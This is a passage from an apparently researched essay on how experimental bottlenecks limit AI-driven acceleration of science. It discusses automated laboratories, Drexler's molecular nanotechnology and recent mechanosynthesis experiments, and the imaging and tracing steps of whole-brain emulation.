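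For other technologies where nobody has measured thousands of similar cases, someone may have to do so before AI can predict the next one. The Protein Data Bank archive took about 50 years to build, but the people who filled it worked by hand and were not trying to train an AI, so a deliberate effort with robots could be much quicker. A small example of such an effort is *The Precursor Genome*, a set of 1,035 reactions between solid powders. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, ran them because the lack of consistent records was holding back attempts to predict such reactions. The collection uses 46 starting materials, which can form exactly 1,035 pairs. Covering even that many combinations systematically took robots, and most useful recipes involve more than two ingredients.

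### Experiments with a minimum length

Some experiments can't run faster than the biological processes they depend on. *E. coli* bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, while many human cells in a dish take about a day. Turning one cell into a billion requires 30 doublings, which take ten hours for the bacteria and about a month for the human cells. Laboratory mice usually live for two to three years, so an experiment that measures their lifespan usually takes that long.

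Researchers can shorten some of these waits. Engineers age plastics and electronics in ovens because, as a rough rule, many chemical reactions run twice as fast for every 10°C of extra heat. At 50°C above the normal working temperature, five years of ageing would take about 57 days. This works only if heat speeds up the process that would destroy the part in normal use. An oven test shows little about a bearing that fails because its surfaces rub together, and a plastic may melt before it ages. Biologists similarly look for early signs, such as a change in the blood, that predict a later illness. To find out whether a sign is reliable, they need at least one study that lasts until the illness appears, which is one reason clinical trials of preventive drugs take so long. Old records may already provide this long-term evidence for familiar materials and diseases, but not for a newly invented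 material.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) argues that experiments are nowhere near their maximum speed. Laboratories complain that good researchers are expensive and scarce, Loosemore writes, not that nature is too slow. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had reached the physical speed limit of experiments just as they ran out of talent, so more researchers would surely find faster methods. An AI that needed to know how a silicon crystal grows, for example, might learn this from a clever small-scale experiment without waiting for the whole crystal to grow.

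The coincidence argument is persuasive, but it establishes only that some improvement is possible. Small samples, for example, heat, cool and mix faster than large ones. The argument doesn't establish the size of the improvement, which could be twofold for one experiment and a thousandfold for another. Loosemore himself accepts that some crucial experiments might be impossible to speed up, and says that nobody can fully identify them in advance. Small samples are also less informative when the researcher is studying something that depends on size. Testing a small version of a large structure helps predict whether the large one will stay intact for a year only if someone has already shown that the two fail in the same way.

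### Why research needs several rounds

Researchers can often save time by running experiments in parallel. Suppose a process works at only one of a million settings, ordered from low to high, and each 20-hour test shows whether the right setting is above or below the one tested. Running one test at a time halves the range with each test, so finding the setting takes 20 rounds, or 400 hours. Running nine evenly spaced tests at once cuts the range to a tenth each round, so it takes six rounds, or 120 hours.

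| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 16.7 days |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 5 days |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 2.5 days |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 1.7 days |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 20 hours |

The first few extra tests save a lot of time, but going from two rounds to one saves only 20 hours and requires about 500 times as many tests. Doing everything in one round also requires a complete list of what to test, which is possible for a single dial but rarely for a real problem. A mixture of 20 ingredients, each at one of ten concentrations, has 10^20 possible versions. Many questions also arise only from earlier results. A team that discovers an unexpected impurity needs another round to find out where it came from, even if it had already tested everything it could think of.

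Faster thinking would give an AI much more time to prepare each round of experiments. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that an AI on existing hardware could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The estimate is based on comparing transistors with neurons, so it describes what might be physically possible and is not a measurement of any AI. At that speed, an AI would have the equivalent of almost 23 years during a 20-hour test to analyse every earlier result and plan for every outcome, more than twice as long as Yudkowsky's physicists had between grids. That should reduce the number of rounds needed, but not the length of each.

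### Laboratories run by AI

Automated laboratories provide some evidence about how these limits work in practice. In 2023, the developers of the A-Lab, an early example, reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Critics questioned whether the materials had been correctly identified and whether they were new. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, the eventual correction upheld 36 of 40 reported successes, classed the other four as inconclusive, and limited the claim of novelty to materials new to the system's own prediction platform. It took more than two years to establish what the robots had made in 17 days.

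A more recent project connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture containing the contents of broken-up bacteria, without growing living cells for each new protein. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of work over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions, typically with 78 recipes repeated four times each. Software checked that the robots could carry out the designs, the robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each reaction produced, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

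The six rounds covered 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, including further tests. The best recipe made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, one of them because GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and filled every well with only two kinds of sugar.

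Although the experiment was called "autonomous", people chose the problem, wrote the instructions that controlled the robots, loaded the materials, prepared the bacterial extract and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. After the first round gave inconsistent results, they reformulated several stock solutions. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and a paper describing the record it was trying to beat. They switched to better DNA and extract at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

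The work comes from employees of the two companies, so outside views are useful. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory held the previous record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. But Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that Jewett also described the recipe as "broadly similar" to his own and said it was hard to know how much his published work had helped. Before it had access to the Stanford paper, GPT-5 had suggested replacing one set of expensive ingredients with cheaper ones, a substitution that was central to that paper. This is good evidence of chemical reasoning, though the idea could have come from older papers in its training data.

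One of the best recipes was less successful with other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried it on twelve more, a standard test clearly showed six and a more sensitive test detected nine. Yields also depended on the container. One recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.72 in the plates used for most of the search, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. The plates were a fast, cheap substitute for the tubes, so the researchers had to retest the best recipes in tubes to find out how well the plate results carried over.

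The timing is more relevant to forecasts than the 40% saving. According to Scientific American, GPT-5 took about an hour per round to analyse the data and propose new experiments, and the reactions usually ran for 20 hours. Six rounds of both would take less than a week, so most of the six months must have been spent on other things, presumably including waiting for instruments, getting better raw materials and fixing the procedure. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast GPT-5 would have saved about six hours. More robots and less manual preparation could have saved months, and a better scientist might have needed fewer than six rounds.

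The drug company Recursion can run far more experiments, up to 2.2 million a week on cells at its Salt Lake City laboratory, according to Scientific American. A four-robot system called Rainbow made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals to find the best recipes for six target colours, then made the chosen ones in batches 30 times as large. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, doubts that the number of experiments matters most. He thinks that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence, and that brute force will only produce a slightly better drug. He has a commercial interest in this view, because his company sells AI for scientific reasoning, but the Ginkgo project is consistent with it, since its 36,000 tests improved a known process and didn't discover a new one.

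Success in these projects was also easy to measure. The AI can judge within seconds whether a recipe worked from a protein's glow or a crystal's colour. Nature's *Automated robot scientists spark debate over the future of lab work* reports doubts about whether such systems would be useful when progress has no clear measure, and says that they struggle with tasks that need more dexterity. A laboratory worker commenting on *Heuristics for lab robotics and where its future may go* expects work with animal and human tissue to take longer to automate than work with bacteria, and expects preparing viruses for gene delivery to be especially difficult. Even the A-Lab, which now runs its cycles roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, stops and messages a graduate student when a rack jams or a sample spills.

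## Molecular nanotechnology and the steps needed to reach it

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed in a 1981 paper that people could design proteins to serve as machines. The machines would hold reactive molecules in exact positions to build things that living cells can't. He explained the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. Most of *Nanosystems* is exploratory engineering that calculates how finished molecular machines would perform. Much less of it covers how to build the first ones, which is the part that determines how long the technology would take to develop.

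### Drexler's molecular factory

*Nanosystems* describes a desk-sized factory that would build products from simple chemicals by mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically holding and positioning the reacting parts. The factory would attach each useful molecule to a small tool, press the tool against the workpiece at a chosen point so that a bond forms there, and then send the empty tool back for another molecule. The smallest devices would make tiny parts, conveyors would carry these to larger devices that join them, and so on up to products big enough to pick up. Computers would control every movement.

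Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the subject in the mid-2010s and listed the performance Drexler had calculated. Tools would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a typical chemical bond, and each device would carry out more than a million operations a second. A factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), and factories could double the total stock of equipment in the same time by building more factories. The devices would be fast because they are small. An arm a millionth as long travels a millionth of the distance, so at the same speed it completes a million times as many movements per second.

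Drexler does not claim that such a factory could make every possible object. He also told Open Philanthropy that describing the process as "atom by atom" is technically inaccurate, since the tools would handle small reactive molecules rather than individual atoms.

### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a family of carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, he argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Two years later, the two men exchanged letters in Chemical & Engineering News, titled *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

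Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, do precise chemistry without them. Atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so a machine only has to steer the whole molecule.

Smalley's next argument was harder to answer. He wrote that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most other materials of modern industry. A machine that works without water, he argued, would need chemistry that nobody has developed. Pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the outcome depends on the simultaneous motion of many atoms. He thought the reactions that would work reliably probably made up only "a very, very short list".

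According to Drexler, conveyors and positioning arms would bring the right molecules together, as water does in a cell. They would also prevent most side reactions by keeping each molecule away from anything it should not react with. If a combination gave the wrong product, engineers would choose another combination or another product. He expected millions of reactions a second, as reliable as the switches in a computer. But these were calculations, and in 2003 neither man could point to an experiment that tested them.

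The National Research Council produced its assessment, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), at the request of the US Congress. Its committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 to discuss whether manufacturing of this kind was technically feasible. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a basis for forecasts. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments, and the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes its call for demonstrations that would supply "ground truth for abstract models". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, stresses the recommendation more than the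 doubts.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, having found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, although it gave the question only two pages and used few sources. The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought that with heavy investment and agreement on a route, people might within a decade develop a version that significantly changed society. Moriarty, the physicist Richard Jones and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone all expected it to take longer.

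### Building with a scanning probe

One route starts from the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip less than a nanometre above a surface. Electrons jump the gap, and because the current changes about tenfold with every 0.1 nanometres of distance, a computer can use it to map individual atoms. The tip can also move atoms. Around 1990, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms, but those atoms only rested on a metal surface. Machine parts need strong bonds, and an operator can't make these reliably without knowing which atoms are at the end of the tip. Operators usually don't know this, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something.

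CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, has found a way around this problem. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope in which structures are built on the probe. The team etches a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall and heats it to 1,200°C, which leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide at the top. On the silicon opposite, they scatter three-legged molecules, each with a pair of carbon atoms pointing towards the probe and capped by an iodine atom. When the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and images the terrace. The molecules all have the same known structure, so changing to a fresh tip means moving to the next molecule.

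To remove a hydrogen atom from the terrace, the researchers raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off, which leaves a carbon atom with a free bond. They line this atom up with the target, set the voltage to zero, and bring the two surfaces 0.2 nanometres closer. Then they pull back and scan for changes. If nothing has happened, they try again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper. In the case they illustrate, the hydrogen atom moved to the carbon at 0.35 nanometres. By their calculations, the hydrogen is more stable on the carbon, but at a larger distance an energy barrier keeps it in place. Pushing the surfaces together removes the barrier, so the reaction works even near absolute zero.

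Adding atoms came next. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, first removed two hydrogen atoms to create a landing site, then pressed a carbon pair onto it. The pair stayed behind when the molecule carrying it pulled away. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and by pressing a second pair onto one already in place, they made a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a third paper from the company, worked on bare silicon without prepared landing sites, where the same tool left its carbon behind only about half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool for removing silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the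 carbon pair, and it worked every time.

| Operation | Temperature | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one of the two pairs to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
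| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These results contradict Smalley's view that pushing molecules together in a vacuum would mostly produce the wrong reaction, at least for the few reactions the company has tried. They don't yet contradict his prediction that the list of workable reactions would be short, because the three papers cover only removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms, all on one crystal face of silicon. A June 2026 commentary, *Mechanosynthesis*, notes that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who contributed to the papers, had worked on the theory for more than two decades, so experiment lagged far behind calculation even for adding a single carbon pair.

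The papers are preprints, and the company hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues disclose that the company has filed patents and that their data are not public. The researchers identify their products mostly by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, which is normal in this field but leaves some room for error. Blue and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the images alone cannot establish what kind of bond joins the carbon atoms.

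The next step is to build a solid object several layers deep, detach it and use it as a part. So far the structures are a few atoms high and fixed to the silicon. Part of the obstacle is that each tool molecule transfers one carbon pair and is then used up, so the probe has to move to a fresh one. A factory would need tools it could reload, and Drexler's products would also need more kinds of reaction. Positioning is already precise enough for single operations, but the operators correct for the instrument's slow drift by comparing successive images, which would be impractical at a million operations a second.

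### How accurate the machines must be

Cowie and colleagues' four operations, done in sequence, produce two four-carbon chains side by side. If each operation succeeds or fails independently, the success rates in the table imply that all four succeed about 70% of the time. At 97% per operation, a sequence of 100 would succeed about 5% of the time, and a sequence of 1,000 less than once in a trillion attempts.

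A factory could tolerate some mistakes by making a product in parts, as long as it could detect the bad parts and discard them. If each part took 1,000 operations, with one error per million operations, 99.9% of the parts would be perfect. The factory could sometimes repair the damage instead. When one of Blue and colleagues' operations knocked loose an extra silicon atom, they picked it up with another tool molecule.

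Measuring such a low error rate would also be slow. A hundred successes in a hundred attempts show only that the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million operations without a failure. At one operation a second, this would take 35 days. At ten minutes per operation, including the images before and after, it would take 57 years, or three weeks with a thousand microscopes. More microscopes would shorten this wait much more than faster thinking would.

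### Building with proteins and DNA

The other route starts with molecules that assemble themselves in water. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone consider it more promising than scanning probes, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the probes. In his reply to Smalley, Drexler wrote that self-assembly would produce the first molecular machines, which would give chemists limited control over where reactions happen. Chemists could then use that control to build better machines out of stiffer materials, and eventually ones that work without water.

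The bacterial ribosome is a natural programmable machine of this type. It reads genetic instructions and adds up to about 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein. Researchers can also make structures of their own design using DNA origami, in which short strands fold a strand of about 7,000 units into a chosen shape. A typical flat structure has around 200 points where chemists can attach other molecules, and one small batch contains about 10^12 copies, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024). The attachment points are six or seven nanometres apart, about forty times the length of a carbon-carbon bond.

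Researchers have also built molecular machines with moving parts. In 2018, researchers in Munich used electric fields to swing a DNA arm to chosen positions on a DNA platform within milliseconds. In 2022, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported designed proteins that assembled themselves into axles inside rings. Electron microscope images showed the rings at several angles, but the machines had no power source to turn them in a chosen direction. Chemists made earlier molecular machines, including those recognized by the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, through ordinary chemical synthesis, and Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* describes this work as still piecemeal.

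Nobody has yet combined these abilities in a designed machine that picks up one building block after another and attaches each at a programmed place, to make something stiffer than itself. The main obstacle is heat. At room temperature, molecules constantly jostle one another, and a flexible arm shakes. The typical sideways movement of its tip is

σ = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and k is the arm's stiffness, the force needed per metre of sideways movement. Suppose an operation fails whenever the tip is more than 0.125 nanometres to either side of its target.

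| Stiffness of the arm | Typical movement at room temperature | Share of operations that miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 newtons per metre | 0.10 nm | 1 in 5 |
| 2 newtons per metre | 0.045 nm | 1 in 170 |
| 10 newtons per metre | 0.02 nm | about 1 in a billion |

Making the arm 25 times as stiff therefore turns an unusable machine into an extremely reliable one. Diamond is a few hundred times as stiff as a typical protein, which is why Drexler ultimately wants to use materials like it. By the same formula, the arm moves only about a ninth as much at 4 K as at room temperature, which is one advantage of working at 4 K.

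A soft machine could avoid the problem by using building blocks that align themselves. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, describes depositing large molecules into large receptors that do not bond if the fit is wrong. The arm then only has to bring the block roughly to the right place. Enzymes, which also have floppy parts, work similarly. However, chemists have to design and make each kind of block, and the product consists of large blocks instead of freely chosen arrangements of atoms.

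Jones doubts that soft machines can lead to hard ones at all. Each new material needs reactions that work in conditions the previous machines can survive, and a protein that works in salty water would not survive the vacuum and dry surfaces that diamond-building tools need. A commenter on *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, a post about design software that Drexler helped to launch, objects that industry still makes hydrogen with iridium, a rare metal, even though bacteria have enzymes for the same job and people have long hoped to engineer them for it. Before anyone designs the machines that would come after engineered proteins, the commenter wants to know why those proteins haven't replaced such materials. Part of the answer may be that proteins were very hard to design until a few years ago. But many enzymes also stop working when they get hot or dry out, and better design may only partly fix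 this.

### The first machine that can copy itself

One milligram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^19 atoms. A single tip placing one atom a second would need about 1.6 trillion years to assemble it, and one placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 million years. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology describes a typical probe microscope as weighing two kilograms and performing ten automated operations a second, and suggests building arrays of tiny microscopes on a chip. Even an array of a thousand tips, each placing ten atoms a second, would take about 160 million years to make the milligram.

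A machine that could copy itself would change the calculation. If it contains N atoms and places f atoms a second, a copy takes

copying time = N / f

A device of a billion atoms, about the size of a diamond cube 180 nanometres across, could copy itself in just under 17 minutes if it placed a million atoms a second. A machine a tenth as long could copy itself about 10,000 times as fast, because it has a thousandth as many atoms and can make about ten times as many movements per second. Starting from a single billion-atom device, 36 doublings would produce more than a milligram of devices. Another 20 would bring the total to over a kilogram, although limits on energy and raw materials would eventually slow this growth.

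| Atoms placed per second | Time to copy a billion-atom device | Time to reach a milligram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 years | 1,140 years |
| 1,000 | 11.6 days | 1.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 10 hours |

For the probe route, the first self-copying machine is therefore the decisive step between a laboratory prototype and useful quantities. Until it works, output grows only as fast as people or robots can build microscopes. Copying the machine then takes only hours, so the total time depends far more on the years spent developing the first one.

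The copying time is based on the device placing every one of its own atoms, including those in its tools, energy supply and control system. Nobody has a complete design showing that all this fits into a billion atoms. The molecular machinery in bacteria copies itself almost as quickly, but it does so in water, out of soft materials, with tens of thousands of ribosomes working at once.

Errors could also stop the growth. Suppose one misplaced atom ruins a copy, while the original keeps working. With one error per billion atoms, about 37% of the copies would work, and the number of working devices would double every 37 minutes. With one error per hundred million, only about one copy in 22,000 would work, and doubling would take about six months. Drexler proposes including spare parts so that a device can tolerate some errors, but these would also add atoms to copy.

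Early machines made of protein or DNA depend less on copying themselves. Ordinary chemistry already produces 10^12 DNA structures in a small batch. If chemists could turn each structure into a device that added about 300 atoms a second, roughly the rate of a bacterial ribosome, the batch would assemble a milligram in about two days. The decisive early step is therefore making a device that can build something new. Self-copying becomes important later, when the machines are made of materials that neither living cells nor ordinary chemistry can supply in bulk.

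### What AI could shorten

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has removed the obstacle that held up his original route. His 1981 proposal depended on designing proteins, which proved possible but remarkably difficult. He thinks that, after 40 disappointing years, AI that predicts protein structures and generates new designs has made this much easier. He still sees a long chain of developments ahead, from systems of proteins through several further generations of materials and devices. He expects design to remain the bottleneck and the pace to depend on AI.

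The first half of his argument has good support. Experts used to spend months designing a protein, often without success, and software can now propose many candidates in a day. AI as capable as top experts could presumably speed up the design of tool molecules and the layout of a whole factory in the same way. Laying out a factory would be an enormous engineering task, but it consists almost entirely of thinking. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of advocates, says the first comprehensive description of an experimental path to a working nanofactory dates from 2025, so even the planning has barely started.

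The experiments in Ottawa fit less well with his expectation that design will set the pace. When the tool molecule pulls away from the silicon, either of two bonds can break, and the carbon pair stays in place only if the bond to germanium breaks first. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium bond was slightly stronger, at 5.200 electronvolts against 5.139, but in practice it was nearly always the one that broke. The difference was too small for the calculation to resolve, and more accurate methods quickly require too much computation as the number of atoms grows. Calculation was a better guide when the difference was larger. Blue and colleagues predicted that replacing the germanium with a carbon atom, with a bond of 5.488 electronvolts, would stop the tool from leaving its carbon behind, and in 163 trials the modified tool never left it behind.

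AI designers could therefore avoid many experiments by choosing reactions with wide margins, but someone would still have to make each new tool, put it in a microscope and count the failures. On the protein route, each generation of machines has to work before it can build the next. Suppose there are five generations and each needs ten rounds of laboratory work. At a month per round, about the pace of the GPT-5 project at Ginkgo Bioworks, the sequence would take a little over four years. At a week per round, it would take just under one. The numbers of generations and rounds are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones, but a forecast of one or two years depends on how quickly laboratories can finish a round and how many rounds AI can skip.

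Past forecasts give some reason for caution. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* cites predictions from 1995 in which Drexler reportedly expected complete molecular assemblers by 2026. Drexler blames the slow progress on a lack of agreement about whether the technology is feasible and how to pursue it. Jones, who estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, thinks the science is hard. If Drexler is right, AI that produced a convincing design could greatly speed up progress by persuading someone to fund the laboratories. If Jones is right, money and agreement would help less, and the time saved would depend on how much of the difficulty comes from a lack of ideas and how much from the slow work of finding out which reactions actually happen.

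## Whole-brain emulation and the steps needed to reach it

Unlike the designer of a molecular factory, someone who wants to emulate a brain has a working example to copy. The difficulty is measuring it in enough detail. A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that process its signals, and at least 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Most synapses are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across.

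In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how whole-brain emulation might be done. They thought extensions of existing technology could achieve it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and found large advances in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and simulating the results. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so some of the remaining delay comes from a shortage of researchers, which AI could relieve.

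The steps have a fixed order. A laboratory records what it can from the living brain, preserves the tissue, and takes images detailed enough to show synapses. Software then traces each neuron through the images to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Researchers work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, run the resulting model on a computer, and check it against the original brain.

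### Preserving and imaging the brain

Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes of losing its blood supply. To prevent this, researchers pump a fixative, a chemical that locks proteins in place, through the blood vessels. In 2018, the Brain Preservation Foundation gave a prize to a team that had preserved a whole pig's brain well enough for its synapses to remain visible under an electron microscope. Nobody knows whether the method also preserves every molecule that an emulation would need. The imaging that follows destroys the brain, which raises questions of consent and means that researchers can't go back and measure something in the living tissue.

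Technicians usually cut the preserved tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each cubic millimetre contains 10^15 volume elements, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, so the whole brain contains

1.2 × 10^6 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^21 volume elements

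A machine that imaged a billion of these per second would take about 38,000 years.

Current electron microscopes are slower. A project led by the Allen Institute in Seattle plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years, using two microscopes that each scan with 91 electron beams at once. Each microscope would therefore image one cubic millimetre a year, or about 32 million volume elements per second at a resolution of 10 nanometres. At this rate, a human brain would take 1.2 million machine-years. The five years presumably include setting up the equipment, so the microscopes may scan faster than this.

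Expansion microscopy, a different method, gives a similar figure. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells, which makes small details large enough to see with a light microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a team that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex this way in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace its neurons. At that rate, one microscope would take about 890,000 years of continuous work to image a human brain.

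The answer depends heavily on the resolution, because halving the size of the smallest visible detail multiplies the number of volume elements by eight.

| Resolution | Machine-years at a billion elements per second | Machine-years at 32 million per second | Storage, at two bytes per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 304,000 | 9.6 million | 19,200 exabytes |
| 10 nm | 38,000 | 1.2 million | 2,400 exabytes |
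| 25 nm | 2,400 | 77,000 | 154 exabytes |
| 100 nm | 38 | 1,200 | 2.4 exabytes |
| 300 nm | 1.4 | 44 | 0.09 exabytes |

An exabyte is a billion gigabytes. Software can already compress electron microscope images by up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the 2,400 exabytes to about 19. A project could also trace each block of tissue as soon as it was imaged and then delete the images, but nobody could check them later for something the tracing had missed.

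X-ray imaging could be much faster because X-rays pass through thick tissue. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of laboratories in Asia and the Pacific, uses synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators that produce intense X-ray beams. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, one beam could image a human brain in 2.3 years, but only at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show individual synapses. Expanding the tissue 11-fold in each direction would improve the effective resolution to 27 nanometres, but it would also increase the volume 1,331-fold, so one beam would need about 3,000 years. If SYNAPSE reached its target of 0.2 cubic millimetres per second, one beam would need about 250 years. Nobody has yet combined X-ray imaging with tissue expansion at close to this scale.

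Imaging a brain is a huge task, but technicians can cut the brain into slabs and image them all at once, so doubling the number of microscopes halves the time. A mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would take one of the Allen Institute's microscopes 450 years, or 90 of them five years. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number at 40 to 50, but the project's own figures imply 90. Imaging a human brain in two years would take 600,000 microscopes, so when the scan could begin would depend on how quickly factories could build them.

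### Tracing neurons and synapses

AI has shortened tracing more than any other step. A neuron can have thousands of branches that wind between those of its neighbours, and tracing means following each branch from one section to the next. In the 1970s and 1980s, the biologists who mapped the worm *C. elegans* did this with coloured pens on printed images. The project took 15 years, although the worm has only about 300 neurons. Today software outlines the neurons, and people correct its mistakes by reconnecting branches it has cut and separating neurons it has joined.

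| Map | Tissue volume | Neurons | Synapses | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* (1986) | about 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | 300 | about 5,000 | 15 years, traced by hand |
| Brain of an adult female fruit fly (2024) | 0.04 mm³ | 140,000 | more than 50 million | 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly (2025) | 0.054 mm³ | 166,000 | not given | fully proofread |
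| Brain of a zebrafish larva (imaged by 2022) | 0.08 mm³ | about 100,000 | not given | proofreading unfinished in 2025 |
| Mouse visual cortex, MICrONS (2025) | 1 mm³ | 120,000 | 523 million | about 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
| Human temporal cortex (2024) | about 1 mm³ | 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons proofread at release |

In 2018, tracing one fly neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. The 2024 map took 33 person-years, or less than half an hour per neuron. Mouse neurons are much harder to trace because each has about 12 times as many synapses as a fly neuron. In the human sample, expert proofreaders needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron even after automated tracing.

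Recording from the living animal also took little of the total time in the MICrONS project, which mapped mouse cortex. The researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in 14 sessions over six days. The programme started in 2016 and published its main results in 2025, when most of the neurons still needed proofreading.

The cost per neuron, including preparation, imaging and tracing, has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for the recent zebrafish work. At that rate, the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and probably more because mouse neurons are larger and more complex. A 2023 estimate put proofreading at over 95% of the cost of such projects, which would leave less than $350 million of the $7 billion for everything else. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer software has already cut the cost of proofreading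 to about that of imaging. They expect a comprehensive mouse programme to need an investment between $100 million and the billion-dollar range.

AI as good as the top experts could finish the proofreading, since it consists entirely of looking at images and making judgements. At 3.5 hours per neuron, people would need about 150 million working years to proofread a human brain. A million AIs working without a break at 100 times human speed would need about four months. They could start on the first slabs while the microscopes imaged the rest.

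Labelling neurons with proteins may make them easier to trace. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives neurons different combinations of 18 proteins, which work like barcodes. If two fragments have the same barcode, software can infer that they belong to the same neuron even when it can't see the piece between them. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But the neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, using genes delivered by a virus. Using the method on a person would therefore mean treating their whole brain with the virus beforehand.

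### Why a connectome is not an emulation

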